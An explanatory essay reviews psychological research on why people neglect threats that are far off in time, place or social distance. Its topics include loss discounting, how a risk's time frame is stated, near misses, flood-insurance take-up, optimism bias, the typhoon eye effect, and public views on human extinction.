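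Researchers therefore analysed the two kinds of discounter separately in three experiments published in 2025. About 100 students at a Chinese university took part in each and had to make real payments to the experimenter. In the first experiment, about 39% of the comparisons used to find each student's preferences indicated negative discounting. The researchers then moved both losses further into the future by the same amount. Students who had wanted to delay losses became more likely to choose the sooner one, while students who had wanted losses early became more likely to choose the later one. Both groups thus chose the smaller loss more often, as if timing mattered less once both losses were further off. Combining the two groups could easily have hidden this, because their opposite shifts in timing would partly cancel out.

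It is safer to describe negative discounting as something many people do some of the time than to divide the population into two types. In the first experiment, most individual students showed no clear change. In the second, students named the sooner loss that would be as bad as a given later one. Of the 99, 37 always discounted positively, two always discounted negatively, and 60 did both on different questions.

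### Does the cost of prevention matter more than the delay?

If many people barely discount future losses, discounting the harm can't fully explain why they neglect it. A householder who gives the flood damage a weight of $625 should buy the $500 pump. If she doesn't, an obvious possible reason is that she has to pay for it now. The extra weight people give to immediate costs is also central to the present-bias model of procrastination.

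*Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices* (2024) notes that laboratory studies rely heavily on choices between two gains. Such choices seem rare in everyday life, where many decisions combine a gain with a loss. Flossing and exercise, for example, have a cost now and a benefit later, and people seem to need a push to do them more than they need to resist a temptation. Buying a flood pump is similar. If the householder thinks of its benefit as a gain, such as money saved, instead of as damage avoided, she might discount it as steeply as a prize, although the experiments described here did not test this.

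The evidence on losses relies heavily on imagined choices, which limits its support for this inference. Hardisty and Weber point to earlier research that found no difference between real and hypothetical choices, but that research was about monetary rewards. The 2025 experiments help because they used real payments and still found a good deal of negative discounting. However, the payments were at most 60 yuan within 99 days, and the researchers gave participants extra money to offset them.

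The delays in most of the studies are also short, and modest discounting over one year can add up over ten. In Hardisty and Weber's third study, 146 participants thought 28 days of worse air starting now would be about as bad as 34 days starting in a year, or 58 days starting in ten years. A day of bad air in ten years therefore counted for just under half as much as a day now. If the householder discounted flood damage to the same extent, $1,000 of it would count as about $483, slightly less than the cost of the pump, so discounting alone could be enough to deter her.

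Hardisty's dissertation includes an experiment with 516 people and delays of up to 50 years, beyond which many of those harmed would belong to later generations. He concluded overall that people discount losses much less than gains, whichever method he used to measure discounting. But people's answers depended on the range and order of the options he showed them, and some methods predicted real choices better than others. The difference between losses and gains, known as the sign effect, is therefore better established than any particular discount rate.

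The size of the loss matters too. In the 2022 research, 259 students marked when in the coming year they would prefer to lose a sum of money. The share who wanted to lose it immediately fell from 46% for ¥10 to 11% for ¥10,000. Similarly, 54% wanted an injection-like pain immediately, but only 27% wanted the pain of having a tooth pulled immediately. Wanting a large loss later doesn't necessarily mean caring less about it. Students facing larger losses of money more often explained that they didn't have enough, and some wanted time to prepare. Still, a flooded home is much more like the ¥10,000 loss than the ¥10 one, so people are probably less eager to get it over with than they are with small losses.

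The experiments also differ from real precautions in a more basic way, because participants know that a loss will happen and choose only when to have it. Many people like to pay a fine today and be rid of it, but a $500 pump may turn out to be unnecessary if the flood never comes. Someone's willingness to pay an unavoidable fine early is therefore weak evidence of whether she would pay for protection she might not need. If she doesn't buy the pump, the immediate cost may have deterred her, or she may simply think that a flood is unlikely.

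## Why does a threat that has not yet struck seem less likely?

A householder who thinks a flood is very unlikely won't buy a pump, however much weight she gives to future losses. A flood can seem less likely than it is because people often hear about the risk as a small yearly percentage, and because most people who live beside a river that rarely floods have never seen it flood. Fear is separate from perceived likelihood, because it tends to grow as a danger approaches even if the odds stay the same.

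### The same risk over a day, a year or a lifetime

A river with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 99% chance of not flooding that year. If a flood in one year doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. This is less than 30% because some thirty-year periods contain more than one flood. The same river has about a 39% chance of flooding within fifty years and about a 1 in 36,000 chance on any given day.

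*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reviews research showing that people tend to think only about the near future. When they do look further ahead, they underestimate how much a repeated risk adds up. Telling them the total risk might therefore change what they do.

In the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people respond differently to the risk of driving when it is given per trip or over a lifetime (*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*). They estimated that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over fifty years of driving, or 40,000 trips, that comes to about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. They gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip odds or the lifetime odds. Of the 41 people who saw the single-trip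 odds, 4 (10%) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime odds expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

However, each group also read a short argument. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so the study can't separate the effect of the time frame from that of the argument. It also measured what people expected to do, not whether they wore seat belts.

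Chaudhry and colleagues ran a better test in six experiments with high stakes and real incentives. Participants chose between a certain loss, such as the cost of insurance, and a gamble that might cost them much more. They chose the certain loss more often when they saw the chance of at least one large loss over a long period. They responded mainly to the size of the percentage, but they took some account of the period, since they responded less strongly when it was longer. The results come from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

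A larger percentage may prompt people to act because they ignore chances below a certain level. In a farming game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could pay $500 to insure against each of several hazards, all with the same average loss. Only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500 and, with it, the farm, while 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. Slovic and colleagues suggest that nobody has the time or energy to worry about every remote danger. They also think people treat insurance as an investment and prefer policies that are likely to pay out.

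A risk should be measured over the same period as the protection against it. A flood barrier may protect a house for thirty years, so its price should be compared with the thirty-year risk. But an insurance policy usually covers one year, and someone who compares the 26% chance of a flood over thirty years with a single year's premium will overrate the policy. Similarly, a driver should compare the lifetime risk of injury with the effort of buckling up 40,000 times.

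In other experiments, people judged a risk to be larger when it was described using a shorter period. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) asked 46 undergraduates to read about mononucleosis, an infection that spreads through kissing. The text described cases as occurring either "every day" or "every year". When the students rated their own chance of catching it from 0 to 100, the average estimate was 22 in the "every day" group and 5 in the "every year" group. In a second study, 64 undergraduates read about radiation from mobile phones, and the averages were 68 for "every day" and 26 for "every year". That is a difference of more than 1.6 standard deviations (d > 1.6), a very large effect for such a small change in wording.

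These results don't contradict the seat-belt study, because Chandran and Menon told their readers only that a significant number of people were affected, without giving figures. A significant number every day could mean 365 times as many people as a significant number every year, so readers of the daily version may reasonably have concluded that the illness was more common. Chandran and Menon themselves use construal level theory to explain the results, arguing that "every day" makes an illness feel closer and more concrete.

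The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. In the first study, the wording barely changed people's estimates of the average undergraduate's risk (26 and 21), although more cases should mean more risk for everyone. In the second, it changed those estimates greatly (72 and 45). In a third study, 153 undergraduates read about heart disease. "Every day" raised their estimates of their own risk from 42 to 56 when the text was about people succumbing to the disease, but lowered them from 42 to 34 when it was about people avoiding it. Both explanations predict this, since more people avoiding a disease also suggests less danger.

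Real warnings usually contain figures, which could reverse the effect. *How to make a risk seem riskier* contrasts Chandran and Menon's explanation with the "ratio bias", a tendency to respond to large raw numbers. If the ratio bias is stronger, 36,500 deaths every year should sound worse than 100 every day, even though the two rates are equal.

### What ten dry years teach people

Many people learn about their river's flood risk from living beside it rather than from statistics. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a flood is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Someone who relied only on those ten years would conclude that the river never floods. About 10% of people would see at least one flood in ten years, and might conclude that floods are ten times as common as they are. The average of all these conclusions would be about right, but nine people in ten would think the river safer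 than it is. Asking the neighbours wouldn't help much, because they have lived through the same years without a flood.

In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Chaudhry and colleagues cite several studies with the same result. One reason is that a short run of experience often contains no rare events. Another is that people rely too heavily on the most recent events, which seldom include a rare one. People who read the odds instead often give rare events too much weight, although they sometimes ignore them, as in the farming game.

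Elke Weber, another psychologist, applied this reasoning to climate change in 2006. If most people have not suffered serious harm from a changing climate, their experience gives them little reason for alarm, whatever they have read about it.

Uneventful experience can also discourage precautions directly. Slovic and colleagues point out that every safe trip rewards a driver for not wearing a seat belt, while a driver who wears one puts up with discomfort for no visible benefit. Cai and Song (2016) observe a similar problem with insurance in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, because people don't experience its benefits until a disaster happens.

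This suggests that a warning about the thirty-year risk might stop working after a few dry years. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this by having people choose repeatedly and learn each time whether a loss had occurred. The effect of the long-term figure stayed the same size. That is encouraging, but the experiment used rounds rather than years, and a householder is unlikely to see the figure each time she decides whether to renew her policy.

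### Insurance after a flood

If people judge risk from recent experience, they would buy more flood insurance after a flood and gradually drop it as the years pass. If they commit the gambler's fallacy and think a flood is "due" after a long gap, they would buy less just after a flood and more later.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used flood insurance records from 1990 to 2007 to study communities across the United States hit by floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Compared with the year before the flood, the number of policies per person was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after. It then fell steadily, and after nine years it was indistinguishable from its old level. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) also found a short-lived increase after floods in Georgia between 1978 and 2010.

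Gallagher's model fitted homeowners' behavior better when recent floods counted for more. When the simulated homeowners learned from fifty years of floods and gave each one equal weight, the results didn't match what people did. Price doesn't explain the increase, because the federal government sets the premiums and doesn't raise them for homes that have flooded. New information doesn't explain it well either, since most communities already had decades of flood records.

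Insurance may fall back after a flood because people forget, but also because some move away and the newcomers may know nothing about the flood. Gallagher couldn't tell which policies ended because the owner had sold the house. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed relatively high in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. However, counties where more people moved in did not differ clearly from the rest.

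The increase doesn't always fade, either. After Hurricane Sandy, it vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but was highly persistent just outside it. People there may have learned something new, because the official maps had not marked their homes as high-risk.

People also respond to floods they have only seen on the news. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, insurance take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community and stayed higher for six years. The increase was just as large in places with a different flood history from the flooded community, so viewers don't seem to have considered how relevant the flood was to them.

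Insurance purchases are an imperfect measure of how likely people think a flood is, because someone may buy a policy out of fear without changing her estimate of the odds. The 9% increase is also relative to a fairly small number of purchases. Chaudhry and colleagues quote an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

### Near misses

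A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck didn't. For example, a hurricane might turn away at the last moment, or trees on a hillside might divert a mudslide around a house. The escape shows that the danger is real and does nothing to reduce it, so it should not make people feel safer.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that a threat that has not yet struck often seems less likely. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, their participants included members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Participants who had had a near miss chose less flood insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Dillon thought that people may know luck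 saved them but still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

In a later experiment about a hurricane, people who read about an earlier near miss that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past. A near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between disasters that almost happened and disasters that could have happened but did not. Disasters that almost happened can make people feel vulnerable, while those that could have happened but did not can make them feel resilient, even if both were equally close.

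These experiments used imagined situations. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) instead had 160 people play for money with a wheel of 18 fields, one of which meant a large loss. Before each spin, participants stated their price for buying or selling insurance. After the wheel stopped next to the losing field, people who stated their prices privately did not change them significantly. Buyers who traded in a market became more cautious, offering about 0.26 units more, compared with an average offer of about 2.2.

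The experiment was a weak test of what happens after a hurricane. Participants saw only two near losses each on average, and they knew that the chance of a loss was exactly 1 in 18, so they could learn nothing about the odds from a near loss. People on a coast don't know their odds so precisely, and have more reason to treat an escape as evidence. The wheel also stopped just before the losing field, which may have felt like almost losing.

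Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after some residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the area soon afterwards. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that found the false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave for Fran. House buyers may even become more wary after a near miss. Researchers often study the prices of homes that a flood narrowly missed, because damage can't explain a fall in their value. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma say such studies have found that recent floods can draw buyers' attention to the risk, and cite a price fall of about 8.3% in one North Carolina county after Hurricane Floyd. Near misses can reassure people, but we can't say that they usually do.

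### Fear as the date approaches

People may feel calm about a flood that is likely within thirty years but terrified when the river starts to rise. Some of the added fear is reasonable, because a rising river makes a flood that night more likely. But fear can grow as a danger gets closer even when the odds stay the same. A plausible reason is that fear prepares the body to fight or run away, which helps only when the danger is close.

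Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their judgements of it. They describe students who agreed, for a small payment, to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. When the day came, many of the volunteers backed out, but students who had declined did not change their minds. If the students had simply been unsure what they wanted, some should have switched each way. They had learned nothing new about how likely the joke was to fall flat, so growing fear is a good explanation. Another possible explanation is that people give extra weight to immediate unpleasantness, and the embarrassment was now immediate.

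Researchers can rarely question people while a disaster is approaching (*Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response*, 2013). In 2019, however, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone over five days when forecasters thought Hurricane Dorian might hit the state (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). About 65% were worried about damage from Dorian, but only 36% were worried about flooding in general. People were more worried when the storm's winds were stronger, but they did not give a higher yearly chance of a flood at their home.

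We would expect this difference if fear rises as danger approaches but judged likelihood does not. However, the researchers asked for a yearly chance, and a resident could sensibly think that a single storm hardly changes it. The survey also shows that people can believe in a risk without worrying about it. About 80% of respondents put their yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 100 or higher, yet 54% said the chance was too low for them to be concerned about the consequences.

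Dorian never made landfall in Florida. When de Wolf and colleagues questioned 255 of the same people several months later, average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Perceived likelihood, concern and expected damage had not changed significantly. The near miss may have reduced worry, but people would probably have calmed down after any storm passed, and the study had no comparison group whose homes were hit.

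### Is elapsed time or missing experience responsible?

The claim that time makes threats seem unlikely may refer to the time since the last disaster or the time until the next one. If people buy less insurance because they forget the flood, the decline depends on the time since it happened. But the decline may instead come from newcomers who never experienced the flood, in which case a reminder aimed at people who lived through it would miss those who most need it.

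A lack of experience also explains why nine in ten people would underestimate a 1% yearly flood risk after ten years beside a river. More time there helps, because the chance of having seen at least one flood rises to 26% after thirty years. People who have had a near miss have experienced the danger, but they may have drawn the wrong lesson from escaping it. Switching between yearly and thirty-year odds changes how likely a threat seems even without a delay or a lack of experience, because the effect depends only on how someone describes the risk.

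Fear depends on the time remaining, but it is much less clear that judged likelihood does. The most direct evidence comes from Chandran and Menon's heart-disease study, in which some students read about people succumbing "tomorrow" or "a year from now" instead of every day or every year. Those who read "tomorrow" put their own lifetime risk at 48 on average, and those who read "a year from now" put it at 37. But only about 19 students read each version of the text, and the large effects reported in small studies of construal level theory have not held up well.

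Residents may think a flood in 2050 is unlikely mainly because none of them has seen their street flood. If so, they would also underestimate the chance of a first flood next week, until the river began to rise.

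## Do threats to other places and other people count for less?

Someone who says that floods happen to other people may mean that her own house is less likely to flood than theirs, or that a flood at their house matters less to her. These are separate judgements, so people can think a danger is greater far from home and still care less about it. In most countries where researchers have asked, people think the environment is in a worse state elsewhere than where they live. Yet people will usually give up much more money for a close friend than for a distant acquaintance.

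### Do people think they are safer than average?

Optimism bias means judging oneself less likely than comparable others to suffer a harm. The psychologist Neil Weinstein made the idea famous with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Overall, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Many of the students seemed to be too optimistic, since a class as a whole can't be safer than its own average.

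Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique with the same main title, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that people with accurate beliefs could produce this pattern for purely statistical reasons. Suppose a village has 95 houses on a hill that never floods and five on the riverbank, each with a 20% chance of flooding in a year. The average chance is 1%. If everyone knows this, the 95 householders on the hill will correctly say that they are safer than average.

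Now suppose they answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to 3 (much more likely). The hill residents are only one percentage point below the average and might choose −1. The riverbank residents are 19 points above it but can't choose anything higher than 3. The village's average answer is then −0.8. A researcher could easily take that for optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. A small survey might also miss the riverbank residents, since about a third of random samples of 20 householders would include none of them.

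Defenders of the evidence for optimism bias replied that this criticism applies mainly to studies in which a group of people compare their own risk with the average person's, and that even there it is less damaging than it seems. It doesn't apply to studies that check each person's estimate against her own actual risk. If a householder on the riverbank puts her chance of a flood at 2% and the real chance is higher, she is too optimistic, whatever her neighbours estimate.

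Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, then ran five studies designed to remove the statistical problems and found no optimism. In two of them, participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, the opposite of wishful thinking. Their conclusion covers only the usual method of asking people to compare themselves with others, which produced most of the famous results, and doesn't address the defenders' other evidence.

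Some of the comparisons may also have a simpler explanation. When people compare their chances with the average person's, they seem to think mostly about their own chances and too little about the other person's. A householder who considers a flood unlikely may say she is less likely than average to be flooded, forgetting that a flood is unlikely for nearly everyone. If so, people should rate their chances as below average for any rare event, good or bad, and above average for any common one. Experiments have found this pattern, including pessimism about common misfortunes, which general wishful thinking wouldn't predict.

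Similar doubts apply to research on climate risk. AlphaGalileo's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* describes a meta-analysis from the University of Gothenburg in which participants in 81 of 83 studies rated their own risk below other people's or below the average. The gap was widest when people compared themselves with broad groups, such as their fellow citizens or humanity, and in countries where the climate risk is relatively low. However, someone in a low-risk country who thinks she is safer than humanity as a whole is probably right, so the results don't show how often the belief is mistaken.

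### Why does the news change beliefs about society more than about oneself?

People can also believe that a problem is getting worse without feeling any less safe. Three studies published in 1984 supported the "impersonal impact hypothesis" that the media mainly affect how common or important people think a problem is in society, and have much less effect on how they judge their own risk.

This difference can be sensible. A report about a flood 500 miles away is evidence that the country has a flooding problem, but it is weak evidence about the householder's river. She has other evidence about her own risk, such as how high her street is and whether it has flooded before. She will tend to trust that evidence over a stranger's experience on television, though it may be misleading, as the example of ten dry years beside a river showed.

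News can affect how people deal with their own risk even if the hypothesis is right. In Gallagher's insurance records, more people bought flood cover in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. Those floods were fairly close, and viewers may have thought their own homes could be next.

### Is the environment always worse somewhere else?

In 2000, the psychologist David Uzzell reported that people in several countries rated environmental problems as more serious the further away the problems were. Researchers call the belief that things are better here than elsewhere "spatial optimism". People may come to believe this if they learn about their own area from daily life and about the rest of the world from the news.

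A 2009 survey asked 3,232 people in 18 countries about the state of the environment in their own area, their country and the world. In 15 of the countries, people thought conditions were better locally than globally. Russians and Romanians thought the reverse, and Indians saw no difference. *Cross-Cultural Evidence for Spatial Bias in Beliefs* (2014), by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, found the same tendency in data from 3,277 people and examined it in a new sample of 1,131. The tendency was stronger among younger and happier people.

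Some of these answers may be correct. Someone who lives in a town with no forest nearby can reasonably say that deforestation is a serious problem for the world but a minor one locally. Similarly, if a few places are extremely polluted, most places will be cleaner than average. Milfont (2020) describes the bias as reliable across cultures, but Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale*, call the evidence on climate change mixed and say that earlier methods often failed to rule out other explanations.

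People tend to be pessimistic about the environment's future. In the 2009 survey, respondents in every country but one expected conditions to get worse, and they did not expect their own area to do better than the rest of the world. *Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm*, a preregistered analysis of answers from 108,946 people, found that they consistently expected climate change to do more harm to future generations. So if people neglect this harm, it is not because they expect it to be minor.

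### The typhoon eye

In surveys of spatial optimism, each person answers questions about two places. Researchers can also question people near and far about the same place. Li, Rao and colleagues (2009) did this in *Psychological Typhoon Eye in the 2008 Wenchuan Earthquake*, after an earthquake in Wenchuan, China, killed more than 69,000 people in May 2008. Between three and eight weeks after the earthquake, they surveyed 2,262 adults, some in the devastated areas and others in undamaged parts of China.

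People closer to the worst damage tended to see less danger. On average, people in undamaged areas thought that residents of the earthquake zone would need to take safety measures in 50 of every 100 aftershocks, while people in the worst-hit areas said 25 (d of about 0.67). The two groups differed less in how likely they thought an epidemic was (d of about 0.36). Li and colleagues named the pattern after the calm centre of a typhoon.

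Researchers repeated the questions after an earthquake near Petrinja, Croatia, in December 2020. The table shows some average answers from both countries, grouped by damage to people's area in China and to their home in Croatia.

| Average answer | No damage | Slight | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenchuan: chance of an epidemic | 37% | 32% | 29% | 28% |
| Wenchuan: psychological workers needed per 1,000 residents | 131 | 150 | 114 | 77 |
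| Petrinja: chance of an epidemic | 46% | 42% | 46% | 32% |
| Petrinja: psychological workers needed per 1,000 residents | 93 | 144 | 237 | 183 |
| Petrinja: respondent's own anxiety, from 0 to 21 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Li and colleagues offered two explanations for the Chinese result. One is "psychological immunization", in which repeated exposure to hardship makes people more resistant to it. The other is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Someone who believes her town is dangerous but can't leave may relieve the discomfort by deciding that it isn't so dangerous.

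*Progression of the “Psychological Typhoon Eye” and Variations Since the Wenchuan Earthquake* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reported two further surveys with 5,216 respondents. The pattern lasted for a year and also appeared when the researchers compared people by their connection to the victims. In the autumn of 2008, people who had suffered economic losses themselves put the chance of an epidemic at 16%, while people who knew nobody with such losses put it at 32.5%. The main pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how much damage people had been exposed to, and how often, which counts against the immunization explanation. Nobody has tested the dissonance explanation directly.

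The residents may simply have known more. The questions were about the earthquake zone, so a person in Beijing had to guess from the news how many doctors it needed, while a resident could see how many had arrived. Residents had also felt many aftershocks and knew that most did no harm. In the worst-hit places, the researchers could interview only people living in Red Cross tents, who were already getting help. No major epidemic had appeared 15 months after the earthquake, which is consistent with the residents' lower estimates but doesn't prove them right.

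The news may explain why people further away saw more danger. *An Agenda-Setting Account for Psychological Typhoon Eye Effect* describes a 2020 survey of 8,170 people across China. The further they were from Wuhan, where COVID-19 broke out, the more they worried about safety there, and the proportion of risk information statistically accounted for the link between distance and worry. This fits the impersonal impact hypothesis, since people far from Wuhan had little information besides the news. The survey doesn't establish that the news caused the worry, because the researchers did not vary what people read.

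In the Croatian study, *A conceptual replication of the Psychological Typhoon Eye effect*, Mertens and Dürrigl (2025) asked 316 people the original questions and also measured their distress, mostly about a year after the earthquake. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five original questions. Depression, anxiety and stress, measured with a standard questionnaire, were all higher among people whose homes had suffered more damage. They concluded that distress usually weakens with distance from a disaster, like a ripple.

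Their evidence about distress is more convincing than their evidence against the original finding. Only ten respondents had severely damaged homes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how they answered the original questions. Some participants skipped those questions or said they didn't understand them. A woman who has lost her home may also be more anxious than a viewer in the capital but still think an epidemic less likely.

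Distress doesn't always weaken with distance, though. In *Psychological Typhoon Eye Effect During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, residents of Wuhan reported less fear and anxiety than people outside the surrounding province. In *Anxiety, Distress, and Turnover Intention of Healthcare Workers in Peru*, by contrast, health workers were less distressed the further they were from Lima, the centre of the country's outbreak. Living near a disaster therefore doesn't reliably make people calm, but there is better evidence that people at a distance sometimes judge a disaster area to be more dangerous than its residents do.

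### How much less does a stranger's loss count?

None of this shows how much people care about a danger to somebody else, which researchers often study through social discounting, the tendency to give an outcome less weight when it affects someone less close. In 2006, Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked participants to imagine a list of 100 people, from their closest friend or relative at number 1 to a distant acquaintance at number 100. Participants then chose between an amount of money for themselves and $75 for someone on the list. The further down the list that person was, the less money participants would give up.

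*Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* gives the formula that describes their choices:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here V is the amount the other person would receive, N is that person's place on the list, k measures how steeply the chooser discounts, and v is what that amount is worth to the chooser. This is the hyperbolic formula for time discounting, with N in place of the delay, and it fitted Jones and Rachlin's data better than an exponential formula. *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* gives an example in which someone chooses between $40 for herself and $55 for person 25. If she finds the two equally attractive, her k is 0.015, because 55/(1 + 0.015 × 25) is 40.

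Suppose the householder has a k of 0.05 and applies it to losses. Her sister is number 2 on the list, so $1,000 of flood damage to the sister's house counts as $1,000/1.1, or $909, to her. The same damage counts as $500 for a neighbour at number 20 and $167 for an acquaintance at number 100. She would pay for a $500 pump to protect her sister, hesitate over the neighbour and refuse the acquaintance, even if she knew all three houses were equally certain to flood.

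This k is realistic for gifts of money. *What Makes You Generous?*, a Chinese study that reproduced the pattern, fitted a k of 0.044 for people raised in the countryside and 0.074 for people raised in cities. *Generalizability is not optional* reports that more than 50 studies in ten years documented social discounting, and that a preregistered direct replication found it too. This is a much better record than that of construal level theory. But according to the same article, these studies used a limited range of participants and methods, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

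Deciding whether to give someone $75 is also very different from deciding whether to help in a disaster. Someone who wouldn't give an acquaintance $20 might still pull him out of a river. After the Wenchuan earthquake, blood banks in other parts of China received so many donations that they had to turn people away, though few donors can have known anyone who would need the blood. The list also stops at 100 people, all of whom the chooser knows. Extending the formula to strangers in another country would require a rank for each of them, which no experiment described here provides.

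### Present and future lives

People who have not been born yet can't be on a list of friends either, so researchers have measured how much they count by asking about saving lives now or later. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported in 1994 on surveys of about 3,000 households. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people 25 years from now, or 44 people 100 years from now. That is equivalent to discounting lives by about 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% a year over a century. Taken literally, the median answer would justify a policy that saved one person today but caused 40 deaths 100 years from now.

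In 2003, Shane Frederick showed that answers like these depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Some ways of asking suggested that people discount future lives steeply, while others suggested that they value them about as much as present ones. Someone choosing between two life-saving programmes may prefer the earlier one because she doubts that the later one will ever deliver, or expects medicine to have solved the problem by then, without thinking that a later death is less bad. A 3.9% discount rate for lives therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much people care about their descendants.

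The loss of future people matters most in judgements about human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only extinction also prevents all later generations from existing.

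*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of the world's population. Participants first ranked the outcomes, and most ranked having no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Those who did were then asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100%. The table shows how many chose the second step, and so thought extinction uniquely bad. The 1,251 British and 855 American participants were divided among the five versions.

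| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to think about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the immediate deaths, which is understandable because killing 80% of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%. When the victims were zebras, participants probably thought less about each death and more about the species. Sterilisation involves no immediate deaths, although its effect in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance.

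They also conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences, because a short reminder of them roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Even then, about half of the British participants and 61% of the American ones disagreed. Some may have understood the point and rejected it because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. In a separate study by the same team, Americans were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. The last version of the question also changed the facts by describing a world without war, crime or sadness. Its effect shows that people care what sort of future would be lost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that future people count for nothing.

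People who had made preventing such catastrophes their main cause gave very different answers. Of the 28 who answered the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They may have joined the cause because of this belief, or come to hold it after joining.

### A danger to everyone

Human extinction is an unusual threat because, if it happened soon, it would happen to us as well as to other people. It should therefore get a high priority if people think it is bad, reasonably likely and preventable. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that most people think it is all three. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Of 185 Americans asked, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

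How much priority Americans gave to reducing the risk of human extinction depended on how they were asked. When the researchers asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These results, like Frederick's, suggest that a single survey question is a poor guide to how much weight people give the future.

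Low estimates of the danger don't seem to explain the ranking. American respondents said that the chance of extinction would have to be about 30% before preventing it came first. In an experiment with 1,000 people, first asking about a danger to a single city of a million people lowered this threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but participants' priorities hardly changed. Teaching people to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their estimates of the risk. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may form these priorities without much reference to their other stated beliefs. They did not properly test another possibility, that people think suffering today has a stronger claim on society's help.

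### What "it will happen to someone else" can mean

The householder might also accept that the flood is likely and that its victims matter, but still think that preventing it is not her job. Uzzell found that people felt less responsible for environmental problems at larger scales and rather powerless over global ones, which they considered the most serious. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how much various groups could do to reduce the risk of extinction, from 1 (nothing) to 7 (a great deal). Governments averaged 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. The question was about ability rather than duty, but few people feel obliged to do something they think will make no difference.

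"It will happen to someone else" can mean that the harm is less likely for me, less important to me, or less my job to deal with. Researchers could separately ask the householder whether her house is more or less likely to flood than one across the river, which of the two she would protect if the pump cost the same, and who should pay for a flood wall. An accurate flood map would help with the first question, but it would not persuade her to pay for a wall that she thinks, perhaps rightly, the council should build.

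## Does making a threat feel closer lead people to act?

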